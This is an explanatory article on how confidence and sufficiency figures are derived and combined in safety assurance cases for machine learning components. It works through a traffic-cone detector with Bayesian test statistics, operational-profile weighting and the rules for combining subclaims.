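# Reporting confidence and sufficiency in safety assurance cases for machine learning components

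## What do "confidence" and "sufficiency" mean in a safety case for a machine learning component?

An assurance case, which many engineers call a safety case, is a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies write them for nuclear plants, railway signalling, military equipment and cars, usually because a standard or a regulator requires one. Sometimes the system includes a machine learning component, whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The evidence then tends to be large and varied, with test scores, reviews of the training data, simulation runs and reports from the field. Some developers reduce it to a single figure for confidence (how strongly an assessor believes that a claim is true) or for sufficiency (whether the evidence and argument are enough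 to accept the claim).

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real cases. They preferred qualitative methods such as peer review and had misgivings about numerical ones. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional contacts, so the sample is only a rough guide to the industry. Researchers still propose numerical methods, and a reader who sees "confidence 0.9" in a report needs to know what the number represents.

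### Claims, argument and evidence

Older safety standards mostly list things to do. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit reason why meeting them is enough. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes the assurance case as an attempt to state that reason explicitly. The case consists of a claim about the system, evidence about how engineers designed and built it, and an argument that the evidence is sufficient to establish the claim. An explicit reason matters most for new technology, which lacks a long record of safe use that could make up for a missing explanation.

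The argument runs from a top claim through subclaims to evidence. Authors often draw it in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at the University of York. SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) is the reference definition. A claim appears as a "goal", a "strategy" explains how the author splits one goal into smaller ones, and a "solution" points to a piece of evidence. Assumptions and other context appear to the side.

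Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* that GSN does not specify whether a claim needs all of its subclaims or only one, or what to do when two pieces of evidence conflict. Experts decide these things by judgement, but anyone who wants to calculate a confidence figure for the top claim has to decide them explicitly.

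Rushby calls the steps of the argument inductive, meaning that each one supports its claim strongly without guaranteeing it. A step may also rest on a condition that is easy to overlook, such as "the list of hazards is complete". Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call such a condition a sideclaim and keep it separate from the ordinary subclaims because, in their experience, much of the remaining doubt concerns these conditions.

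### Why learned components strain the method

Conventional software assurance depends on someone writing down the correct behaviour for every input and then checking the program against it. Nobody can write a complete specification like that for finding traffic cones in an image. The safety consultancy Adelard, in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK nuclear regulator, observes that if one existed, developers could probably build the function without AI. In practice, they write a high-level requirement and collect labelled examples, and the examples become the real specification. If the training images contain no cones lying on their sides, the specification omits that case, and no document records the omission.

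Because behaviour comes from data, the usual repairs work less well too. A programmer can often trace a bug in ordinary code to a single line and change it. Repairing a learned model means changing the data or the training, and the new model may behave differently on any input, including those the old one handled correctly. Testing also provides less evidence, since a model's output can change sharply between two very similar images, and a pass on both proves little about a third that lies between them. Adelard concludes that in many cases no amount of testing is likely to raise confidence to the level that engineers expect for conventional software. It made that judgement with nuclear safety in mind, and a driver-assistance function with an attentive human at the wheel may need less confidence.

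The road environment is another difficulty. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify, and attributes it partly to an environment too complex and unpredictable to describe in full. The road and the car can also change after testing. If a contractor switches to a different style of cone, or the carmaker fits a new camera, last year's test results apply to a situation that no longer exists.

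### How AMLAS arranges the evidence

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) responded to these problems in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* by tying the safety argument to the stages of model development. A later journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), works through the process for a stop-sign detector.

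In the first stage, engineers set the scope by describing the vehicle and its surroundings and allocating safety requirements to the component. For instance, it must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. In the second stage, they translate this requirement into terms that suit a model. The model must score at least 0.90 for overall detection quality, and must also do so across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. The third stage concerns data, which should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the fourth, the engineers train the model. In the fifth, verification, they test it on inputs absent from the training data. In the sixth, they check that the component still meets the system's safety requirements once it is running in the vehicle.

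Each stage produces documents. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a learned pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, reports a total of 34 evidence artefacts. A single figure for the whole case has to summarise all of them.

In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, the forerunner of AMLAS, York researchers Picardi, Paterson and colleagues insist that the claim concerns the component's safety requirements rather than its performance as such. A high score supports the claim only if somebody has shown why that score, on that data, makes the vehicle safe.

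### The cone detector

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a component that finds traffic cones in camera images to help a driver-assistance function recognise construction zones on highways. The component uses YOLOv8, a standard object detector, and runs in a driving simulator. In testing before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106.

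Suppose that the top claim is "the cone detector is acceptably safe for the construction-zone function within its operating domain", where the operating domain is the range of roads, weather and speeds in which the function should work. The five subclaims below are illustrative and do not come from the researchers' own argument:

- The requirements are adequate: a detector that meets them is safe enough for this function.
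- The test data represent the roads on which the function will operate.
- Recall, the share of real cones that the detector finds, meets its threshold. Take the threshold to be 95%.
- Detection holds at night and in rain.
- The field record shows no excess of misses.

The 2,440 test cones are direct evidence for only one of these claims, the one about recall. Judging whether the requirements are adequate takes engineering analysis. For example, recall does not count false detections, yet a car that brakes for a cone that is not there can be hit from behind. The claim about night and rain needs tests in those conditions, and the researchers were still somewhat uncertain after a short night-time run in the simulator because it produced too little data. There is no field record at launch, and compiling one later is awkward because the true position of every cone is known in a simulator but not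 on a real road.

How well the test data represent the roads can matter more than the recall figure. A detector might find 98% of cones by day and 80% at night. On a test set where one cone in ten is at night, it scores 96.2%. If four in ten of the cones it meets in use are at night, it finds 90.8%. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of learned components situation by situation, builds on earlier work that reached the same conclusion, that a reliability claim should be weighted by how people actually use the system.

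### Four quantities that look alike

Measured performance is the result of counting. The detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, a recall of 95.66%. This figure describes one model on one set of images.

Statistical precision describes how much that result might be off because of which images happened to be in the test. If the 2,440 cones were independent draws from the roads in question, a 95% confidence interval for the true recall would run from about 94.8% to 96.4%. But they probably aren't independent, because cones stand in rows and whatever hides one tends to hide its neighbours. In one simulated scene that Herd, Heinemann and colleagues show, the detector got several cones wrong at once, probably because they blocked each other from view. Clustered misses like these mean the interval should be wider. No interval of this kind accounts for the possibility that the images came from the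 wrong roads.

For assurance cases, Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence in a claim as the assessor's subjective probability that the claim is true. The same test result can therefore justify different levels of confidence in different claims. An assessor who starts with no view about the recall and accepts the cones as independent should end up about 93% confident that the recall is at least 95%, but only about 18% confident that it is at least 96%.

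The risk of harm also depends on how often misses lead to injury and how bad the injuries are, so relating it to a miss rate takes several steps. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues start with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful human driver. They then work out how many signs the car will meet and how many frames the camera gets of each. For the cone detector, a miss rate of 4.3% might be nearly harmless if the misses are scattered and the neighbouring cones still mark the lane, but deadly if the misses fall on the first few cones of a lane closure at night.

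The probability that a component will succeed on the next case is easily confused with confidence that its performance is adequate. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues express their judgement of the model-performance claim as an opinion, which consists of three numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. They count each cone found as evidence for the claim and each cone missed as evidence against it, which gives a belief of 0.9558, within a tenth of a percentage point of the recall. This number makes sense as a degree of belief that the detector will find the next cone, but not as a degree of belief that its performance is adequate, because the calculation doesn't use the required threshold. If the requirement had been 99% recall, the same counts would still have given 0.9558, even though they are very strong evidence against that claim. They then add uncertainty by hand, on the grounds that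 too little is known about the quality of the dataset, but this adjustment doesn't account for the threshold either.

### Uncertainty in the world and in our knowledge

Even someone who knew the detector's true recall exactly could not say whether it would find the next cone, which might stand behind a lorry or in a cloud of spray. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or uncertainty in the world. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty in our knowledge. It concerns facts that are fixed but that we have not established, such as the true recall or whether the test images left out wet roads. More testing can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty.

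Many safety claims involve two numbers, a frequency and a level of confidence. In "we are 93% confident that the detector finds at least 95% of cones", the 95% refers to how often the detector finds cones on the road, and the 93% to how strongly the assessors believe the claim. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, treat this as the normal form of a dependability claim, in which the case supports the claim at a particular level of confidence. Leaving out either number causes problems. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, note that "more assurance" can mean that engineers now believe something stronger about the software, or that they believe the same thing more firmly.

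Probability suits some kinds of uncertainty better than others. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* uses a scale from the economist Sheila Dow that runs from measurable chance at the bottom to doubt about one's whole picture of the system at the top. Uncertainty about the cone detector's recall is low on this scale, and a confidence interval is a reasonable way to express it. Whether the test data are complete enough to represent the roads is higher, and any probability assigned to it is largely subjective. Whether the engineers have thought of every condition that matters is higher still and, according to the paper, would be assessed mainly by qualitative judgement. A table that gave each of the five subclaims a confidence to two decimal places would hide these differences.

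### What may a reader conclude from "confidence 0.9"?

A figure of "90% confidence" means very little on its own. It could be a recall of 90%, a detection score like the 0.90 in the stop-sign example, or the level of a statistical interval. Some authors use "confidence" for how settled a judgement is in either direction. In the terms that Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use, an assessor who is nearly certain that a claim is false has high "first-order confidence". A sufficiency score of 0.9 grades how well evidence and argument support a claim, and it should not be read as a 90% chance that the claim is true unless it is defined as a probability.

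Sufficiency also requires a decision about how much confidence is enough, which depends on what happens if the claim is false. Confidence of 0.9 might be enough for a dashboard warning light but far too low for a car that steers itself through roadworks.

On the most favourable reading, competent assessors give a probability of 0.9 to the precise claim that the detector misses at most 5% of cones in its operating domain. If the claim is true, the chance that the detector misses the next cone is at most 0.05. If it is false, the 0.9 puts no limit on that chance, so a cautious reader has to allow for it being as high as 1. The law of total probability, which Littlewood and Strigini use to turn confidence in fault-free software into a prediction about failures, then gives an upper bound of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145, almost three times the rate in the claim. The 2,334 cones the detector found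 in testing are good evidence that it won't miss every cone, but a reader who has only the 0.9 doesn't have that evidence.

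## How do test results become confidence in a single claim?

Of the cone detector's five subclaims, the one about recall is the easiest to assign a probability to, because it has test counts behind it. The subclaim is that the detector's true recall, the share it would find of an unlimited supply of cones from the same roads, is at least 95%. In testing, the detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones.

### From counts to a probability

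If the detector finds each cone with probability p, the true recall, independently of the others, then the number it finds follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of exactly these results is proportional to p²³³⁴ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁶. Nobody knows p, but some values fit the counts much better than others. The expression is about 470 times as large at p = 0.96 as at 0.94, but only about twice as large as at 0.95.

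Getting from there to a probability for the claim takes Bayes' theorem and a prior, which is a distribution describing what the assessor believed before the test. Herd and Heinemann use a uniform prior when they have no better information, so that every recall from 0 to 100% starts out equally likely. Multiplying this prior by the expression above, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives a Beta distribution with parameters 2,335 and 107 (each count plus one). Confidence in the claim is the area under this curve to the right of 0.95, which is 92.8%. Moving the threshold changes the answer a great deal:

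| Required recall | Confidence after 2,440 cones | Confidence after 24,400 cones with the same measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 96% | 18% | 0.3% |

The measured recall is 95.66% throughout the table. Reporting it as "confidence 0.96" would be close to the correct confidence for the 95% requirement, but only by coincidence, and far off for the 96% requirement. The confidence that true recall is at least the measured 95.66% is slightly less than 50%.

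The choice of prior matters little here. Using the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, changes the 93% figure by about half a percentage point. The choice would matter much more with a few dozen cones instead of 2,440.

### Tests with no failures

Some requirements are far stricter than a 95% success rate. Suppose a component may fail on at most one input in 1,000, and engineers want to demonstrate this with a test that has no failures. A component that fails on exactly one input in 1,000 passes all n independent tests with probability 0.999ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% at n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,995 tests. Roughly 3,000 failure-free tests therefore support the requirement at 95% confidence.

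Strictly, that 95% means that a component worse than the requirement would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The Beta calculation with a uniform prior gives the probability that the claim itself is true, which reaches 95% after 2,994 tests without a failure, so the two readings nearly coincide here. The number of tests needed grows in inverse proportion to the claimed failure rate, so a claim of one failure in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. For a claim of one in 1,000, a single failure during testing raises the number needed from 3,000 to about 4,740.

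By the same formula, detecting 59 cones without a miss would support a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence, a slightly higher lower bound than the detector achieved with 2,440 cones and 106 misses. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't account for the fact that all 59 cones might stand in two or three construction zones on one sunny afternoon.

### Weighting errors by how often inputs occur

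In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) try to include in the calculation how often each kind of input occurs in use and how the model behaves on inputs close to those in the test set, both of which a plain count of test results leaves out.

They estimate the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong. "Random" means drawn from the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs that the component will meet in use. They divide all possible inputs into m small cells. Each cell i has a weight wᵢ, the probability that the next input falls in it, and an error rate λᵢ, the share of inputs in the cell that the model gets wrong. The overall failure probability is

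λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ.

This is the same sum as for a detector that finds 98% of cones by day and 80% at night, with thousands of cells instead of two. The work lies in estimating the terms:

1. They choose the cell size. All inputs in a cell should share one correct label, so they find the smallest distance in the data between two examples with different labels and make the cells smaller than that.
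2. They estimate the weights with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over each data point and adds up the bumps.
3. They draw random inputs inside each cell and count the model's errors. Labelled data in the cell supply the correct answer. If the cell has no data, they use whichever label the model itself gives most often. A cell with conflicting labels counts as wrong throughout.
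4. They combine the estimates and their variances, treating them as independent, and report an upper bound on λ. For 97.5% confidence this is the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations.

Their worked example is a small two-dimensional problem set by Siemens Mobility, with 62,500 cells. The average error rate over all cells is 0.30%. Weighting by use raises it to 0.49%, because the model's mistakes cluster near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs are also most frequent. The upper bound is also 0.49% after rounding. (Their results give a "variance" of 0.000004, which reproduces this bound only if it is really a standard deviation. As a variance it would put the bound near 0.9%.)

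The model's error on ordinary test data was 1.8%, well above either bound. Dong and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the model is robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its answer. But if the test points come from the operational profile, as the method assumes of its data, the test error estimates the same probability as λ, and robustness does not adequately explain so large a gap. Step 3 may explain part of it, because when the model is wrong everywhere in an empty cell, the majority vote picks the wrong label and the cell appears to have no errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that voting is a strong assumption wherever the model does worse than guessing.

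Images have far too many possible values to divide up this way. Instead, the method compresses each image to a handful of numbers, estimates the weights from the compressed data, and tests only a random sample of small regions around known images. At this step, the formula accounts only for uncertainty from sampling the regions, not for errors in the weights or the local error rates.

The method can still reveal effects that a robustness score would miss. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed images, improved the estimated reliability of an underwater vehicle's object detector. For a ground robot that recognises traffic signs, the same kind of training cut average precision on test data from 0.98 to nearly 0.81, and the estimates indicated that it could make the detector less reliable overall.

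### Confidence that changes from moment to moment

A single failure probability describes a model's average behaviour. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) instead recalculate confidence while the system is running. Their assurance measure is the probability that a stated property holds, given what the system has observed.

The example is an unmanned aircraft that taxis without a pilot. A neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far the nose wheel is from the runway centreline, and a conventional controller steers accordingly. The property is that the true distance stays under 2 metres.

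The aircraft's true distance from the centreline can't be observed directly during taxiing, so it is inferred with a dynamic Bayesian network, a probability model that links quantities at one moment to those at the next. The model divides the aircraft's possible position into nine intervals, seven of which lie within 2 metres of the centreline. It assigns a probability to each interval using the current image, the previous position, the neural network's previous estimates of distance and heading, and a flag for unusual images. The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities for the seven central intervals, which is the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. In a simulated run it was about 95%. The model also forecasts six steps ahead, each a third of a second long.

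To act on the measure, they set a threshold with engineers from their industry partner. The claim no longer holds once the probability of being 2 metres or more off reaches 30%, and the aircraft can then slow down or stop. This loose threshold is a compromise between the risk of leaving the runway and stopping too often. It lets the claim hold with as little as 71% confidence.

They checked these decisions in simulated weather and lighting that neither model had seen in training. The hardest case was an overcast midday, with a neural network trained on clear-weather images. When the aircraft was out of bounds, the neural network's estimate showed this only 1% of the time, while the assurance model detected it 99% of the time. But the assurance model also wrongly dropped the claim in 20% of the cases where the aircraft was within bounds. Late on a clear morning, the assurance model detected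 80% of the violations and the neural network detected 20%.

Good decisions at a 30% threshold do not show that a reported 95% is right 95% of the time. An earlier version of the method, first presented in 2019 and described in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023), came closer to testing that. It uses a statistical model to predict the neural network's error on each image, along with a standard deviation. On new images from familiar conditions, 68% of the actual errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two. Correct margins would have contained 68% and 95%, so the two-standard-deviation margins were slightly too narrow. For roughly the first 350 images of one run, the margins grew abnormally wide and still missed some errors. The predicted uncertainty also changed noticeably in fog and in the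 evening, and Asaadi and colleagues suggest using such changes as a warning that conditions no longer match the training data.

A comparable measure for the cone detector would be the probability that it has found every cone in the scene ahead. A car could use this to decide when to hand control back to the driver. It would not establish whether the detector's recall is at least 95% across the operating domain.

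### Allowing for use outside the operating domain

Whoever approves a function before release needs a figure that accounts for future use, including times when the car is somewhere the tests did not cover. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) includes these cases in the calculation.

In one example, a component may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without giving a warning, and testing must establish with 99.99% confidence that it meets this target. A component exactly at the limit would miss about 200 signs in 100,000 test images. To reach the required confidence, the tested component must miss fewer than 149.

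That calculation covers only public streets in Germany. The car might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. Since nobody can sample everything outside the domain, Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there. If q is the share of use outside the domain and f is the failure rate inside it, the overall failure rate is at most f × (1 − q) + q. They set q at 0.0005, which lowers the permitted f from 0.0020 to 0.0015.

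Monitoring during operation lowers the estimated failure rate. Suppose a monitor flags 85 of 200 failures in testing. It is credited with catching 30% of failures, the cautious end of what that result supports. A GPS check also catches 99% of trips abroad, which are assumed to make up half of all use outside the domain. Labelling mistakes raise the estimate. In the worst case, every wrong label hides a failure, so the rate of wrong labels is added to the failure rate.

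| What the calculation includes | Failure rate the test may show, at its upper bound | The same if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Also use outside the domain | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Also a monitor for failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Also a GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

With test results only, the wrong labels reduce the permitted number of misses from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64.

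By the same formula, if just 1% of the cone detector's use falls outside the operating domain, its recall inside the domain must be almost 96% to keep the overall miss rate to 5%. This requirement lowers confidence in the claim from 93% to about 21%.

The 99.99% confidence also needs care, because it comes from statistics on test images, while the 0.0005 rests partly on expert estimates. Kläs and colleagues say these estimates should be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence, but it is unclear how anyone would check that. They are more cautious about learned monitors meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs. They recommend using these monitors but doubt that a quantitative argument should count their benefit, because there is no representative sample of everything outside the domain to test them on.

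### Would the evidence look different if the claim were false?

An assessor may also want to know how much one piece of evidence contributes. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the measure log [P(e | c) / P(e | not c)], which compares how probable the evidence e is if the claim c is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. The measure is positive when the evidence favours the claim, zero when the evidence is equally probable either way, and negative when it counts against the claim.

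*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by Bloomfield and Rushby, applies this kind of comparison to a test oracle, a means of judging whether a system's test outputs are correct. The evidence for trusting the oracle is that it performed well on a previous version of the system. Without knowing more about the oracle and the requirements, an assessor has no reason to think that an unsound oracle would have done worse. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, which is closely related to Good's, is therefore zero, meaning that the evidence gives no support for trusting the oracle.

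For the cone counts, the Beta calculation already contains the ratio. The uniform prior gives a 5% chance that recall is at least 95%, and the counts raise this to 93%. The odds move from 19 to 1 against the claim to about 13 to 1 in favour, so the counts are roughly 240 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. For a recall of at least 96%, confidence rises from 4% to 18%, a ratio of about 5. The counts support this claim too, but it is still probably false. Weight of evidence measures how much a result should change an assessor's confidence, but the final confidence also depends on the prior.

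Both ratios overstate the strength of the evidence, because "the claim is false" includes recalls such as 20% that no competent engineer would have expected. The evidence is much weaker against a plausible alternative, as the factor of two between 0.96 and 0.95 shows.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies these measures to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. It adds that a second piece of evidence contributes more when it is surprising given the first or different from it. Testing the detector on another thousand cones in daylight would probably give the same result whether or not it works at night. The detector could easily pass or fail a night-time test, so that test would be more useful even with far fewer cones.

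### What has to be true for the figure to hold

None of the formulas can justify the step from "the detector scored well on this sample" to "the detector is good enough on the road". In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019), Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues state this step as an explicit implication: if the measurement on the sample exceeds its target, then the component meets its safety guarantee with the required probability on all inputs that satisfy the stated assumptions. To defend this implication, an assessor has to argue that the sample could have exposed the relevant faults, that it represents the real inputs, that the measurement correlates with the guarantee, and that the result extends to unsampled inputs, including ones that cause failures for unknown reasons.

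An experiment with a pedestrian detector illustrates the first of these conditions. Using 383 street images from Munich, researchers masked the lower half of each detected pedestrian and measured activity in parts of the neural network that respond mainly to legs and feet. Those parts were active for 80% to 85% of unmasked pedestrians but for no more than 25% of masked ones. In one case the figure fell from 85% to 5%. A count of hits and misses would not have revealed this reliance on the lower body, which matters when people stand behind a pushchair or a parked car. The experiment measured activity inside the network, so it does not show how many such pedestrians the detector would miss.

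*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes the general problem as a gap between the estimated failure rate and the actual rate in operation. The size of the gap depends partly on whether the data are complete and whether the measured property relates to safety as assumed. Running more tests of the same kind does not establish either.

For the cone detector, the 93% depends on at least five conditions:

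- The test images represent the roads on which people will use the function. If the mix of day and night is wrong, adding images with the same mix only narrows the Beta curve around the wrong value.
- The labels are correct. Under the worst-case rule of Kläs and colleagues, 1% of wrong labels would use up a fifth of the permitted 5% miss rate. The test would then have to demonstrate 96% recall, and confidence would be 18%.
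- The cones are independent. If four neighbouring cones carry no more information than one, the test is worth about 610 cones, and confidence falls to about 74%.
- Recall is the right thing to measure. In operation, Herd and Heinemann monitor something else: they count a violation when the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. A detector can keep its overall recall above 95% and still produce frames like that, and these may be the ones that matter most to the driver.
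- Nothing relevant changes after release. Kläs and colleagues let the share of use outside the domain grow with time, as signs and traffic scenes change. Under that model, confidence declines from the day of release even if the detector itself stays exactly the same.

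## How do probability rules combine several claims into one figure?

The 93% confidence in the cone detector's recall covers one of five subclaims. To reach an overall figure, an assessor also needs a confidence for each of the other four and a combination rule, which is a formula that turns the figures for several subclaims into one for the claim above them. The assessor starts from the evidence and applies a rule at each step of the argument until the top claim has a figure.

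The choice of rule can affect the combined figure more than the evidence does. In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby apply seven rules to the same three subclaims, with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and get results from 0.55 to 0.997. The most pessimistic rule leaves 150 times as much doubt (one minus confidence) as the most optimistic. All seven rules are correct applications of probability theory, but they rest on different assumptions about why the argument has several subclaims and whether those subclaims tend to be wrong together.

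### Why the subclaims are there

In *Combining Software Evidence*, Weaver, Despotou and colleagues (2005) borrow two terms from a textbook on argument. In linked support, each subclaim covers a different aspect of the claim above, and the argument fails if any one is missing. In convergent support, each subclaim backs the whole claim on its own. For the cone detector, "the requirements are adequate" and "recall meets its threshold" are linked, because high recall doesn't help if the engineers set the wrong requirement. A test on recorded images and a drive around a closed track would be convergent if both were meant to show that recall is at least 95%.

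Each extra linked subclaim could also be false, so adding one should not raise confidence. An extra convergent subclaim should help, because it gives the engineers another chance to catch a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider subclaims that each cover a different case, such as one hazard or one set of operating conditions.

In their comparison below, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the three confidences and d₁, d₂ and d₃ the matching doubts.

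| Rule | Formula | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), or 0 if this is negative | All subclaims must hold; they may depend on each other in any way | 0.55 |
| Product | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | All must hold; they are independent | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | c₁ × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) | All must hold; each builds on the ones before | 0.761 |
| Plain average | (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 3 | Each covers a separate part; the parts matter equally | 0.85 |
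| Weighted average | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | Each covers a separate part; the weights w add to one | 0.865 |
| Maximum | the largest of c₁, c₂, c₃ | Each addresses the whole claim; they overlap completely | 0.9 |
| Product of doubts | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | Each addresses the whole claim; their doubts are independent | 0.997 |

The chain uses two extra judgements: confidence of 0.89 in the second subclaim if the first is true, and 0.95 in the third if both others are. The weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. (The formula that Bloomfield and Rushby print swaps the last two weights, which would give 0.86.)

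### When every subclaim has to be true

The chance that at least one statement is false is never more than the sum of the individual doubts. Here that sum is 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.45, so confidence that all three subclaims are true is at least 0.55, however they depend on each other. If they are independent, that confidence is exactly 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.612.

The combined confidence also can't exceed 0.8, because the three subclaims can't be more likely to be true together than the least certain of them is alone. This limit rules out four of the seven rules for linked support. An assessor who needs all three subclaims and reports their average, 0.85, overstates the confidence, whether or not the subclaims are independent.

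The conditional chain gives the exact answer if the conditional judgements are right. It suits subclaims that describe a sequence. For example, getting a faulty cone detector off the road requires monitoring to detect the misses, engineers to confirm the fault, and an update to reach the cars. People naturally estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one worked, which gives the conditional probabilities used in the chain. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the chain to a similar sequence in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*.

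In earlier work, Bloomfield and Rushby used the product of confidences or the sum of doubts at every step. They no longer recommend either for general use, partly because confidence shrinks at each step up the argument, so the top claim always ends with very low confidence. If a case had 34 pieces of evidence, as many as the published SMIRK case, and each deserved 99% confidence, the product would be 71% and the sum of doubts would give 66%.

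A low figure isn't necessarily wrong, though. If a claim depends on 34 uncertain things, 66% is the correct lower bound. The stronger objection is that both formulas largely ignore how the argument is structured. Multiplying 34 numbers gives the same result in any grouping, so a case with 34 indispensable claims scores the same as one with 17 claims that each have a backup. Adding a second, different test of a doubtful claim would lower the overall figure. Bloomfield and Rushby still suggest using both formulas as a supplement, because they are very sensitive to a single weak subclaim and so show where to look again.

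### When each subclaim covers part of the ground

Averaging applies when an argument splits a claim into separate parts. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example with two hazards, 60% of the risk comes from the first hazard alone, 30% from the second alone, and 10% from everything else, including both at once. With confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three parts, the weighted average is 90.5%. This is the law of total probability, which requires that the parts don't overlap and together cover every case.

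Averaging also requires the right kind of claim. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the cone detector is adequate by day and 50% confident that it is adequate at night, and nine in ten construction zones are encountered by day. The weighted average, 86%, is a reasonable confidence for "the detector is adequate for the next construction zone", because that zone will be encountered either by day or at night. But the top claim covers the whole operating domain, so it is false if the detector is inadequate at night, and confidence in it can't exceed 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby don't spell out the parent claim in their hazard example, so a reader can't tell whether 90.5% is the right confidence for it.

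### When each subclaim covers the whole claim

The product of doubts applies to convergent support, where separate pieces of evidence each support the same claim. Suppose engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. They are 95% confident of this from testing and 90% confident from static analysis, which examines the code without running it. If the doubts are independent, the chance that both methods have missed something is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

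If the two methods miss the same faults, static analysis adds nothing, so confidence stays at the larger figure, 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for this maximum rule except as a cautious limit when nobody can justify assuming the methods are independent.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the product of doubts can be further from the right answer when confidence in the individual subclaims is low. For two subclaims at 49% each, it gives 74%, but the right answer is 49% if they address exactly the same concerns and 98% if they address entirely different ones. This is true of the confidence figure, but for safety the doubt is often what matters. In the example of unreachable code, complete overlap lowers confidence only from 99.5% to 95%, but it makes the doubt ten times as large.

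The assessor's starting opinion can also create an overlap. Suppose the assessor was 80% confident that the program had no unreachable code before seeing any results. Both the 95% and the 90% then include that opinion, so multiplying the doubts counts it twice. Bayes' theorem counts it once and gives 97.7% if the two methods err independently, which leaves more than four times as much doubt as multiplying the doubts does.

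### Sideclaims multiply the result

Many steps also depend on a sideclaim, such as "these subclaims cover every hazard" or "the two lines of evidence are independent". Bloomfield and Rushby first combine the subclaims with whichever rule fits, then multiply the result by the confidence in the sideclaim. Assessors can multiply by a further factor if the inference itself is uncertain. With 80% confidence in a subclaim, 90% in the sideclaim and a factor of 0.95 for the inference, confidence in the parent claim is 68.4%.

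For the cone detector, the claim that the test images represent the roads could serve as a sideclaim to the recall result. If the engineers are only 80% confident in that claim, the 93% falls to 74%.

Multiplication gives the claim no credit if the sideclaim is false, which can be too harsh. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% from testing and static analysis by 90% confidence that the two are diverse enough. The result is about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. But if the two methods had the same blind spots, the test results would still count. If they are allowed to support 95% confidence in that case, the total is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%. Giving no credit is easier to defend when the sideclaim is "the list of hazards is complete", because nobody has analysed a hazard that is missing from the list.

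### Shared doubt about assumptions

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, study what happens when the doubt concerns the assumptions behind the evidence. Let α be the chance that the claim is false even though the evidence is favourable and its assumptions hold. Let p be the chance that the assumptions are false, in which case they cautiously treat the claim as false too. The doubt left by one line of evidence is then at most

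α(1 − p) + p.

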